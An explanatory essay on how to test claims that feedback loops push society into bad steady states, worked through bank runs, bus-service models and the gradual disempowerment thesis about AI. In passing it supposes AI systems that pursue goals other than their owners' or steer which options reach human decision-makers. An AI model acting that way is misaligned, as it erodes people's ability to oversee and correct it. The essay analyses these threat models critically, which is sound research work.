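# How to assess claims that reinforcing forces are driving society toward a bad steady state

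## What these claims say and the terms needed to test them

Many arguments about the future of society claim that some process feeds on itself, and so will carry society to a bad condition and hold it there. One such argument is that automation costs people their wages, people without wages buy less, and firms with falling sales automate further to save money. Another is that people hand their thinking to machines, lose the ability to think without them, and then hand over more. Arguments of this form are sometimes right, and banks have failed in much this way. But they are easy to believe even when they are wrong, because every step can be plausible while something outside the loop stops the process. Testing them requires a few terms from economics and systems analysis (the study of how the parts of a system act on one another), most of which can be explained using a bank run.

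### A bank run

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw any day, and it lends the money out for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this mismatch can make even a sound bank fail. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model using small numbers.

A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the $100 into loans that pay back $2 per dollar at the end, but only $1 per dollar if the bank calls them in halfway. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws halfway. Twenty-five depositors will need their money then, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank calls in $32 of loans, the other $68 grows to $136, and each of the 75 who waited gets about $1.81, which is more than the $1.28 they would have received by withdrawing halfway.

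Now suppose a rumour leads everyone to expect 60 withdrawals. The bank would have to call in $76.80 of loans to pay them. The remaining $23.20 would grow to $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the 40 who wait, less than the $1.28 paid to each depositor who withdraws. A depositor who doesn't need cash, and may even know the rumour is false, now does better to withdraw. Her withdrawal leaves less for the others and gives them more reason to follow her, until the money runs out at the 79th withdrawal. The fear of withdrawals thus causes withdrawals that justify it. This is a *reinforcing loop*, a circle of causes in which a change leads to further change in the same direction.

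A *steady state* is a condition in which the opposing forces cancel, so the system stays put unless something disturbs it. This bank has two, one in which 25 people withdraw and one in which all 100 do. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that no depositor could do better by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. Both are also *stable*, meaning that the system returns after a small disturbance. In *Multiple Equilibria*, the written version of his Nobel lecture, Dybvig (2023) compares stability to a ball that rolls back after a nudge if it sits in a hollow but rolls away if it is balanced on a hilltop. With Diamond's numbers, depositors who expect 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still wait if they can, and those who expect 97 instead of 100 still run.

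A *threshold* separates starting points that lead to one steady state from those that lead to the other. Here it is an expected withdrawal rate of 56.25 percent. A scare that starts below that level dies out, while one that starts above it becomes a *runaway*, a change that keeps growing until it meets a limit, in this case an empty bank. In general, a runaway occurs when the *loop gain* is above one. The loop gain is the further change that one unit of change produces after one pass around the loop, relative to the restoring force.

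The last of these terms is *lock-in*, the persistence of a state after its cause has gone. Diamond points out that a newspaper story can start a bank run even among readers who know it is inaccurate, because they expect other readers to act on it. A correction the next morning would not reopen the bank, which would already have called in its loans at a loss. Dybvig's example is a loan for a half-completed shopping centre, which would sell for little. In a slower case, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped to make one railway track gauge standard where there had been more than twenty. That gauge remained standard after the war.

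### What ends a run

Governments usually stop runs with deposit insurance, a promise to pay depositors even if the bank fails. The power to tax makes the promise believable. An insured depositor gains nothing by rushing to withdraw, so the loop never starts. Insurance is a *counteracting force*, which means anything that slows, stops or reverses the claimed drift, whether or not it forms a loop. Insurance removes a link from the existing loop without forming one of its own.

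A lender of last resort, normally the central bank, instead lends to a bank that cannot turn its assets into cash quickly enough. As withdrawals rise, it lends more, so the bank has to call in fewer loans and depositors can more safely leave their money in. This is a *balancing loop*, a circle of causes in which a change produces effects that counteract it. Dybvig considers it less reliable than insurance, because depositors may doubt that the central bank will lend when needed. A bank can also suspend withdrawals, but the effect depends on what depositors believe. In Diamond's simplest case, the threat of suspension is enough to prevent a run, so the bank never has to carry it out, but Dybvig warns that people who expect a suspension may rush to withdraw before it happens.

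A balancing loop also has to be strong and quick enough. The systems analyst Donella Meadows judges its strength relative to the disturbance it has to correct, and its delay relative to how fast things are changing. She writes that if the delay is long and the damage becomes irreversible past some point, the result is overshoot and collapse. Silicon Valley Bank, a large American lender that failed in March 2023, is a fair example of a correction that came too slowly. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Fed supervisors were planning to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk when it collapsed. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on the 10th, the day the California regulator closed the bank.

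The authorities moved faster over the following weekend. *Bank Regulation*, a review by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, records that on 12 March the Treasury approved a guarantee for all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme the same day, and by 19 April banks owed it about $74 billion. The agencies judged that more runs would probably have followed without the guarantee. They may well have been right, but they were assessing their own decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

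Diamond and Dybvig's model assumes that a bank's assets are riskless, to show that a run can happen without bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank, however, had real weaknesses well before the panic. It depended on uninsured deposits, had removed its protection against rising interest rates, and had failed its own tests of whether it could raise cash under stress. The reinforcing loop of withdrawals caused its final collapse, but these weaknesses contributed. A social decline may likewise have other causes, even when someone has correctly identified a reinforcing loop.

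### Why sensible people can stay in a bad steady state

Economists call a steady state an "equilibrium", which means balance and doesn't imply that the balance is good. A bank run is an equilibrium, yet in Diamond's example depositors as a group receive $100 if everybody panics and $168 if nobody does. Dybvig calls the run bad for everybody, which is true before people know their place in the queue. Once they know it, those at the front who needed cash anyway have lost nothing.

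The prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tried out on colleagues in 1950, leads to a bad outcome without panic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Arbital, an online reference work, gives the game payoffs from 0 to 3, where more is better. In each cell of the table, the first number is prisoner A's payoff.

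| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A confesses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by confessing and 2 by keeping quiet. If B confesses, A gets 1 by confessing and 0 by keeping quiet. So A should confess either way, and so should B, and they end with 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by both staying silent. Neither can improve their own result alone, since a prisoner who switches to silence while the other confesses drops from 1 to 0. This outcome comes from an *externality*, a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Here, confessing always raises the confessor's payoff by 1 and lowers the other prisoner's by 2.

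The prisoner's dilemma has no reinforcing loop, because the players reach the bad outcome in a single move, whatever they expect of each other. Reassurance can end a bank run, since a depositor who becomes convinced that the others will wait does best to wait too. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where each prisoner does best to confess even if convinced that the other will stay silent, so somebody has to change the payoffs or the rules. Anyone who claims that society is stuck should say which of these two situations it resembles, because the remedies differ.

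Players can also escape the dilemma under some conditions. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, noted that if the game repeats with no fixed end, there is another equilibrium in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. The threat of permanent defection can keep both silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a version in which either player may decline to play, for a payoff between 1 and 2. Mutual confession is then no longer an equilibrium, because either player would gain by walking away. Testing a claim that everyone is caught in such a dilemma therefore requires checking its assumption about which moves people have.

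### Trend, loop and steady state

People who warn of a drift toward a bad steady state usually make three claims together. They claim that some quantity has been trending in one direction, that a loop exists that could keep it moving, and that the movement would end at a steady state.

A trend can exist without a reinforcing loop, and a loop can run without reaching the predicted steady state. Silicon Valley Bank is an example of both. Its deposits were already falling in 2022, but slower business in the technology sector could account for much of that trend without any customer fearing for the bank. The loop took hold on 9 March 2023, when withdrawals began to cause further withdrawals. The steady state would have been a general run on banks with uninsured deposits, which did not happen. An analyst who extended the 2022 trend into 2023 would have been right that deposits would keep falling,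 but could not have told from the trend whether a loop would form or where it would end.

*Thinking in Systems*, a primer on feedback, treats a pattern that persists for a long time as a first hint of a loop, but the pattern alone is little more than a hint. Suppose an account holds $100 and earns 2 percent interest a year. Compounding is a reinforcing loop, and after twelve years it brings the balance to $126.82. If the bank instead paid a flat $2 a year, there would be no loop and the balance would be $124. Even with perfect data, the difference after twelve years is less than $3, and social data are never that clean. Testing the links in the supposed loop gives better evidence. If the owner deposits extra money and the yearly interest rises as a result, the interest depends on the balance and there is a loop. If the bank still pays $2, there is no loop.

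A reinforcing loop can exist without driving a trend. At any bank with uninsured deposits, fear can lead to withdrawals that cause more fear, yet on nearly every working day no run occurs. Loops also rarely act alone. A quantity may be subject to several reinforcing and balancing loops of different strengths, so finding one of them does not settle which way the quantity will go. A reinforcing loop can also amplify a recovery as readily as a decline.

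We can know that a reinforcing loop drives a trend without knowing where the trend will end. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which language models learn from what people write, people increasingly act on what the models produce, and later models learn from those people. The paper calls the loop's long-run consequences "genuinely unknown". Conversely, showing that a bad steady state exists does not show that society is heading for it or is near the threshold.

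The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that people lose influence over their own institutions bit by bit as AI takes over the work. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that two leading versions of the thesis extrapolate present trends and count only the feedback that makes matters worse. He lists opposing forces, such as organised resistance, but does not measure them. His objection shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that its conclusion is false.

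The question matters for the long-term future because a stable state can last a long time. If a country loses a tenth of its income for two centuries rather than two years, the total loss is a hundred times as large, and most of it falls on people who are not yet born. A stable bad state can persist because small efforts to leave it fail, but stability does not make it permanent, since a large enough push can still carry society back over the threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for the permanent disempowerment of a surviving humanity. People must have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence on machines alone does not meet that condition.

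### The order of the tests

It saves work to run the cheap tests first. There is no point in collecting data on a claim that nobody has stated clearly.

1. State the claim so that evidence could count against it: which quantity, which loop, which end state, and by when.
2. Calculate whether the loop gain exceeds one.
3. Find the counteracting forces and ask whether they will last.
4. Check the published models, both of layoffs and consumer demand and of lost skill and knowledge, for the assumptions that produce the result.
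5. Look in real societies for thresholds and for shifts that outlasted their causes.
6. Measure *displacement*, the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did, against *reinstatement*, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage.
7. See how earlier predictions of the same kind turned out.
8. Decide who must prove what, and how much proof is enough to act on.

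## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a resident says that the town's buses are in a death spiral. Nobody disputes that passenger numbers have fallen for five years. But the resident hasn't said whether the service will close or only shrink to a few school routes, or whether this will happen next year or eventually. If no future passenger count could prove the resident wrong, the council has nothing to test. To make the claim testable, the resident has to specify six things.

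1. What quantity drifts. Bus journeys per week will do. "The state of public transport" will not, because two people can watch the same buses and disagree about it.
2. What each causal link is, and its sign.
3. Where the drift ends, whether at no buses at all or at ten a day.
4. How long it takes.
5. Compared with what. Journeys may be down on five years ago and still be higher than they would have been without the new bus lane.
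6. By whose standard the end is bad. A pensioner without a car and a motorist stuck beside an empty bus lane may disagree.

A link is positive if more of the cause produces more of the effect, and negative if it produces less. Fewer passengers bring in less fare money, less money pays for fewer buses, and fewer buses attract fewer passengers. All three links are positive, so a drop in passengers leads to a further drop. In general, a loop is reinforcing if it has no negative links or an even number of them, and balancing if it has an odd number. If the council raises its subsidy whenever fare money drops, it adds a second loop with one negative link. That loop works against the decline, but the signs alone do not show whether it is strong enough to stop it.

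A claim that omits the sign of each effect, positive or negative, can leave even the direction of change open. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) follows two human abilities, reasoning about new problems and stored knowledge, as AI spreads. The model produces decline, improvement, the loss of any steady state, or oscillation, depending on how AI changes the links within and between these abilities. Someone who claims only that AI "reshapes how people think" could cite any of these outcomes as confirmation.

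### Four forms of claim

The same fall in bus use could support four different claims.

One version of the claim is that competition yields a single inefficient outcome. For example, each commuter gets to work sooner by car, whatever the others do, although everyone would arrive sooner if they all took the bus and left the roads clear. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Testing it requires evidence about payoffs (whether driving really is faster for each person) and available moves (whether commuters have any way to hold one another to taking the bus).

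Another claim is that the town has two stable states. Fares from full buses pay for a service every five minutes, which keeps the buses full, while fares from nearly empty buses pay for only one an hour, which keeps them nearly empty. Supporting this claim would require finding similar towns that stay in different states under the same conditions, or a town that stayed in a new state after a temporary push.

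The resident may instead mean a runaway, in which each round of cuts drives away more passengers than the last until no buses run. Testing this claim requires finding out whether the losses grow from round to round, and what would stop them.

Finally, outside conditions may be moving the steady state itself. If cars get cheaper every year, the number of passengers at which the bus service settles falls every year too. Cheaper cars start the fall, though the loop between passengers and buses may make it steeper. This claim needs evidence that bus use follows car prices across towns and years.

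Two experiments, real or imagined, help to tell the forms apart.

| Form of claim | After one year of free fares | If car prices stop falling |
|---|---|---|
| One inefficient outcome | Commuters go back to their cars | Nothing changes while driving is still faster |
| Two stable states | A large enough rise in passengers lasts | A town with empty buses keeps them |
| Runaway to a limit | The decline resumes from a higher number | The decline continues |
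| Moving steady state | Passengers return to the number that car prices now support | The decline stops |

The forms can combine. A bank run has two stable states with a runaway between them. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how AI assistance affects people's capacity to adapt, and combines two stable states with a moving one. Up to a critical amount of assistance, capacity can settle at a high or a low level, with a threshold between them. Beyond that amount, only the low level remains, and people end up there however capable they were at first. Training people back above the threshold would work below the critical amount of assistance but fail beyond it, where only reducing assistance would help.

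Data that fit a model may not settle which form of the claim is right. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) claims that there are two stable states. A population that starts out self-reliant stays so over a wide range of machine capability, and one that starts out dependent stays dependent. The paper fits its model to the fall in average mathematics scores in PISA, an international school test, between 2003 and 2022. But all four forms can produce a falling average, so the fit is weak evidence for this one. Countries with similar technology that settled at different levels and stayed there would be much better evidence.

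### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The main current example is the gradual disempowerment thesis, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The machine learning conference ICML later published it as a position paper under the title *Position*.

It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thinking, which limits how badly they can neglect people. As AI replaces that labour and thinking, this dependence disappears, and voting and buying have less influence as well.

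The economic argument is that once AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person, firms that keep the person lose business to firms that don't. Wages then fall, and people who earn less have less say in what the economy produces. That is plausible for people who live on wages, but Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the income would go to the owners of the machines, who are human. When Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever. The step from lost wages to lost ownership is therefore an assumption.

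The political argument, as Duvenaud makes it, is that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. A state whose machines do the work and the fighting would no longer have that reason. This is one explanation of democracy among several, and even if it is right, the thesis holds only if rights also erode once the need for citizens is gone. Rights might instead outlast that need, in which case society would be locked into a good steady state.

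In the political argument, unemployment could raise or lower citizens' influence, depending on whether governments give way to protest or crack down on it. People without jobs have more time to protest, which could make governments more responsive. When Wiblin raised this point, Duvenaud replied that governments would restrict protest because it had become so effective.

According to the cultural argument, the need to work and survive has kept culture from turning against people, because beliefs that stopped their followers from working or staying alive tended to disappear with them. Once machines do the work, a group with such beliefs no longer falls behind economically, and by then AI systems may make most of what people read and watch. Even Davidson accepts that this restraint would weaken. But people would still be the audience, and the thesis assumes that their choices would not keep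 culture in check.

Kulveit and colleagues then connect the three arguments. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and changes in culture alter how people behave in politics and the economy. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a full loop in which culture that has stopped serving people leads to politics, and then economic regulation, that does not serve them either. That regulation leads to faster adoption of AI, which damages culture further. The paper's evidence is the effect of social media recommendation algorithms on political debate, elections and trust. This evidence is relevant to the links from AI to culture and from culture to politics, but not to whether the resulting politics would speed up the adoption of AI.

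The table rewrites the three arguments as signed chains. The sign in front of each item belongs to the link that leads to it.

| | Signed chain | Argued for | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI use → (−) wages → (+) people's say over production → (+) limits on AI use → (−) AI use | Competition makes firms replace people | Owners lose their say as well as workers |
| State | AI use → (−) the state's need for citizens → (+) citizens' rights → (+) limits on AI use → (−) AI use | States extended rights because they needed people | Rights lapse when the need does |
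| Culture | AI use → (−) culture's dependence on human producers → (+) its fit with human interests → (+) limits on AI use → (−) AI use | Harmful beliefs used to handicap the groups that held them | Audiences do not supply the missing restraint |

Each chain has two negative links, so each is a reinforcing loop. Every chain also includes an easily overlooked link from people's influence to limits on AI use. This link holds only if people would use their influence to hold AI back. If they would rather have more AI, because it makes goods cheaper and life easier, then reducing their influence does not speed up adoption, and the chain does not form a loop.

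The thesis could still hold in that case, because it is mainly a claim about a steady state that moves as AI becomes more capable relative to people. As AI improves, people can keep less influence, whether or not losing influence causes further losses. The phrase Jedlička quotes from Kulveit and colleagues, "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", fits an outside trend of this kind better than a loop. Competition with only one outcome, an inefficient one, explains why firms and governments would go along with the trend even if they disliked where it led. The reinforcing loops, if they work, make the decline in influence steeper.

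Kulveit and colleagues also claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible, which needs separate evidence. The loss might be irreversible because nobody will forget how to build capable AI, so the steady state never moves back. Or there might be a threshold beyond which people could not recover their influence even if AI use fell. Evidence that AI will stay capable does not show that such a threshold exists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the search for thresholds among the research priorities in Kulveit's paper, so the threshold is still a hypothesis. The 2026 paper adds that researchers have not yet developed a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

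Other versions of the thesis differ in form and in end state. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes people who hand decisions to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose their abilities through disuse, and become less and less able to resist. If that loop is strong enough, it is a runaway and could continue even if AI stopped improving. In a version by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Jedlička also examines, harms accumulate until society collapses. In Kulveit's version, institutions may keep working efficiently, but no longer for people.

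### Most people or all people

Suppose a hundred people each hold one unit of influence. If one of them acquires all hundred units, the average is still one, but the median falls from one to zero. If AI systems instead take ninety units and people share the other ten equally, everyone keeps a tenth of what they had. Most people lose influence in both cases, but humanity as a whole loses it only in the second. A single score for "human influence" can hide this difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence, and acknowledges that the score does not specify how influence is distributed among people.

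Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, offer a way to measure both. On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can decide the outcome. Such a group is a decisive coalition, and it is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. This council has ten minimal coalitions of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They also warn that AI can shift power without holding a seat, by shaping which options reach the people who vote.

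In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a dictator, a company board or a group of AI systems, so anyone who predicts this end state also has to name the coalition's members.

The two versions of the thesis also need different mechanisms. Most people would lose influence to a few if wages fell while ownership stayed unequal and states stopped depending on their citizens, even if AI systems always did exactly what their owners told them. For all people to lose influence, owners, ministers and generals would have to lose it too. That could happen if AI systems persistently pursued something other than what their owners wanted, or if competition forced even these people to hand over to AI decisions they wanted to keep, because they would otherwise lose to rivals who did. Davidson finds the first version much more convincing. The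 example of the English aristocracy supports only that version, because the industrialists who overtook the landowners were people too.

### Handing over decisions

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to change the goal, and a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting. It also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and helpers whose goals fit one's own. By this definition, a passenger who gives a taxi driver an address still controls where she ends up, even though she has delegated all the driving. She loses control if she cannot change the address, if nobody notices a wrong turn, if a flooded road leaves no way through, or if the driver is heading somewhere else.

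People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A car passenger has no say over the gears, but that doesn't affect where she arrives. She can also lose control without anyone else gaining it, as when the car breaks down and leaves her stranded. A measure of how much power AI systems have is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of what people can still achieve.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, likewise treats deferring to an AI as neither harmful in itself nor proof of disempowerment. Duvenaud told Wiblin that good politicians already depend on human advisers, and that AI advisers may help them represent voters better in the short run.

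The share of work done by AI is therefore a poor measure of who is in control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this point about programmers who let AI write all their code, and suggests testing the human overseer instead. Suppose one official in each of two benefits offices reviews 200 AI recommendations a day, and an auditor plants 20 wrong ones in each pile. One official catches 18 and the other approves all 20. AI drafts every decision in both offices, but only the second official is a rubber stamp. A reader replied to the post that oversight can also fail because an institution fears liability or responds slowly, so the auditor should also check whether the decision changes after the official objects.

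### Time, baseline and standard

Duvenaud expects the average person to do well at first, as goods and services become cheaper. In the interview with Wiblin, he described a comfortable period, possibly a long one, that ends when the machine economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce, perhaps land or power. This doesn't give a date, because the timing depends on how fast the economy doubles. Growing to a thousand times its present size would take about ten doublings, which is 200 years if it doubles every twenty years and ten years if it doubles annually. Duvenaud thinks people may lose the competition for political power before then.

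Living standards could rise during such a period while people's influence fell, so they would be the wrong quantity to test. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because in the future he considers most likely, the gradual process gets some way and then AI developers fail to align a system with human goals.

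The thesis also assumes that institutions are reasonably well aligned with people now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that assumption. If a government already ignores most of its citizens, they have less influence to lose, and AI may not be the reason they have little in 2040. Measuring citizens' influence on the same institutions before they adopt AI would help to show whether AI reduced it.

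Duvenaud judges the outcome by a standard he holds, that something like existing humans should decide what happens to the future. Wiblin pointed out that if some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks of them, machines might bring them about after people had lost control. On those grounds, someone could accept every causal link in the thesis and still deny that the steady state is bad.

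### The thesis in testable form

The following version specifies all six items. Its dates and percentages are examples, and a proponent could choose others as long as they did so before the data came in.

1. Quantity: the share of major decisions, in a fixed sample of governments and large firms, that people can still change when they see reason to. Auditors plant errors and check whether the decision changes. They report one figure for all people and another for those outside the top posts and the richest 1 percent.
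2. Links: organisations that keep people in their decisions lose ground to those that use AI instead (−). The less organisations need people, the less they respond to them (+). The less influence people have, the less they can limit AI use (+).
3. End: the share falls below 10 percent and stays there although people try to raise it. In the weaker version this is true of people outside the top posts and the richest 1 percent. In the stronger version it is true of everyone.
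4. Time: within thirty years of the date when AI can do most paid work for less than people charge.
5. Comparison: the same organisations in 2025, and similar organisations that adopted AI later.
6. Standard: the judgement of the people who live under the arrangement and know how it makes decisions.

Evidence could count against the links long before the thirty years are up:

- Organisations that keep people in charge do as well as their rivals for ten years after AI becomes cheaper. Competition would then be too weak to drive the process.
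- Citizens keep their say in states that no longer depend on their labour or their taxes.
- Early adopters of AI show no larger fall in the measured share than late adopters. Something other than AI would then probably be causing the drift.
- Organisations regularly take decisions back from AI and keep them, which would count against irreversibility.

If ministers and owners can still overrule their AI systems after thirty years but almost nobody else can, the stronger version is false and the weaker one is true. Growth in AI use alone would not support either version, and rising living standards would not count against either.

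## Calculating whether a reinforcing loop wins

The signs of the links show that the loop between passengers and buses is reinforcing, but the town could lose a tenth of its passengers this way or all of them. The outcome depends on the loop gain, which here is the size of each round of losses relative to the one before.

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose a new car park leads 100 bus passengers to switch permanently to driving, and every two passengers lost lead to the loss of one more because fare income falls and the bus company cuts the timetable. The second round of losses is 50 passengers, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5, so the total loss approaches 200. The loop reduces ridership in every round, but the decline levels off at twice the original loss.

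With a gain of g, an initial change of 1 grows to a total of

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives gS = g + g² + g³ + …, which is the same sum without its first term. So S − gS = 1, and

S = 1/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, every round is as large as the first, and the total has no limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the formula no longer applies (for a gain of 1.5 it gives −2, which is meaningless). The change then keeps growing until something saturates, for example when the buses run out of passengers.

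A reinforcing loop therefore need not produce a runaway. Roe's review of feedback in the earth sciences, *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (2009), calls the belief that it must a common misconception. The climate contains many reinforcing loops with gains below one. For one group of temperature feedbacks, *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) calculates a gain of 0.605, which multiplies the initial effect by 2.53. Terms need checking when comparing such figures, because Roe calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the total amplification.

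The gain of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose fares pay for 60 percent of the bus service and the council pays a fixed sum for the rest. If 10 percent of passengers leave, the budget falls by 6 percent, and so does the number of buses. If every 1 percent cut in buses drives away half a percent of passengers, another 3 percent leave. The gain is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the original loss of 10 percent grows to about 14 percent and stops there. On these figures, the loop is real but too weak to cause the death spiral the resident predicted.

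Economists call each of these strengths an elasticity, the percentage change in an effect when its cause changes by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to assess whether AI that speeds up AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration. It multiplies the elasticities along each loop, adds up the loops and compares the total with one. Because the paper models growth, a total above one means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Multiplying the links also gives a reason to doubt long chains of social causes. Five links with a strength of 0.8 each give a loop a gain of only 0.33, so a long loop is weak unless some of its links magnify the change.

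When several loops act on the same quantity, their gains add up, but their amplifications do not. In an example from Roe, one loop alone would multiply a change by 1.5 and another by 2. Their gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which add to 5/6, so together they multiply the change by 6. A third loop with a gain of 1/3 would bring the total to 7/6 and cause a runaway, although none of the three could do so alone. A balancing loop counts as a negative gain. If the council added a subsidy with a gain of −1/2 to Roe's two loops, the total would fall from 5/6 to 1/3 and the amplification from 6 to 1.5.

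A high gain also makes a system slow to settle. Suppose each round of bus losses takes a year, the buses lose 100 passengers in the first round, and the gain is 0.9. After five years they have lost about 410 passengers and will eventually lose another 590. Each year's loss is smaller than the last, but someone who sees passenger numbers fall every year might think the decline will never end.

Researchers have measured such gains in financial markets, where one price change can trigger others. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) sums the rounds in the same way to estimate what fraction of price changes were responses to earlier ones. But even with records of every trade, the answer depends on the method. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), one analysis of futures on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, found a rising gain and attributed it to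 automated trading. Another found that the gain stayed constant over a decade, at very close to one. Few social loops have data nearly as good, so a claim about one should give a range for the gain.

### A model with two stable states

So far the gain has been a fixed number, but in most real loops it changes as the process goes on. Losing the first few buses may hardly bother anyone, losing the next few may make the service useless to many people, and by the end few passengers remain to be driven away. A model with one equation can represent this:

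dx/dt = 0.05 + x²/(0.25 + x²) − bx

Here x is the share of the bus service already lost, from 0 for a full timetable to 1 for no buses at all, and dx/dt is how fast that share changes per month. The 0.05 is a steady outside push, such as cheaper cars. The middle term is the reinforcing loop, the further loss that earlier losses cause. It is about 0.04 when a tenth of the service is gone, 0.5 when half is gone and 0.8 when all of it is gone. The last term is the restoring force. The council brings back lost buses at a rate proportional to how many are missing, and b is the strength of its effort. The numbers are invented, but they produce behaviour typical of many models with this structure.

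At a steady state the three terms add up to zero. If b is 1, one steady state is x = 0.25, since 0.05 + 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.25. Clearing the fraction gives (x − 0.25)(x² − 0.8x + 0.05) = 0, which has two more solutions, at about 0.07 and 0.73. The rate is −0.012 at x = 0.2, so the loss shrinks there, and +0.015 at x = 0.3, where it grows. The state at 0.25 is therefore the threshold, and the other two are stable.

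The gains confirm this. The local gain is the slope of the reinforcing term, 0.5x/(0.25 + x²)², divided by the slope of the restoring term, b. It is about 0.53 at the good state, 1.28 at the threshold and 0.59 at the bad state. Because the gain is above one at the threshold, a few extra buses there would start a recovery that continues by itself.

Changing only b changes which steady states exist.

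| Council's effort (b) | Steady states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 (stable) | The service recovers from any loss |
| 1 | 0.07 (stable), 0.25 (threshold), 0.73 (stable) | Depends on whether the loss starts above or below 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 1 (stable) | All the buses go, whatever the starting point |

Two stable states exist only while b is between about 0.87 and 1.11. The reinforcing term is the same in all three rows, so someone who studied only that loop could not tell a town with a secure bus service from one about to lose it. For the same reason, a gain means little without a stated restoring force. More generally, Roe notes that gains calculated against different reference systems cannot be compared directly.

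### Lock-in

The same model shows how a temporary cause can have a lasting effect. At the start, b is 1 and 7 percent of the service is lost. The council then reduces its effort to save money, which lowers b to 0.85. The good state no longer exists, but the loss grows slowly at first because the push toward greater loss is very weak. After 20 months the loss is only 14 percent. If the council then restores b to 1, the loss falls back to 7 percent.

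If the council waits 36 months, the loss reaches about 87 percent, and restoring b to 1 brings it down only to 73 percent, where it stays. The town is left with about a quarter of its original buses, even though the council is making the same effort as before the cut and cars are no cheaper. The loss takes about 29 months to reach the 25 percent threshold, but less than seven more to pass 85 percent.

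The town can still get its buses back, but only with more effort than was originally enough. Raising b to 1.2 removes the bad state. The council would have to keep b at 1.2 for about nine months, until the loss fell below 25 percent, and could then return it to 1. So lock-in in this model depends on how large a push anyone can make. Anyone who claims that a social change is irreversible should likewise say how large a push would reverse it and why nobody could make one.

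### When a small change has a large effect

The formula 1/(1 − g) assumes a constant gain, so it is reliable only for small changes well away from a threshold. When b is 1 and the system starts in the good state, raising the outside push from 0.05 to 0.055 increases x by about 0.011 according to the formula and by 0.012 in the model. When b is 0.88, just above the value at which the good state vanishes, the formula predicts that the same increase in the push will raise x from 0.10 to 0.15. In the model, that increase removes the good state, and x climbs to 0.95.

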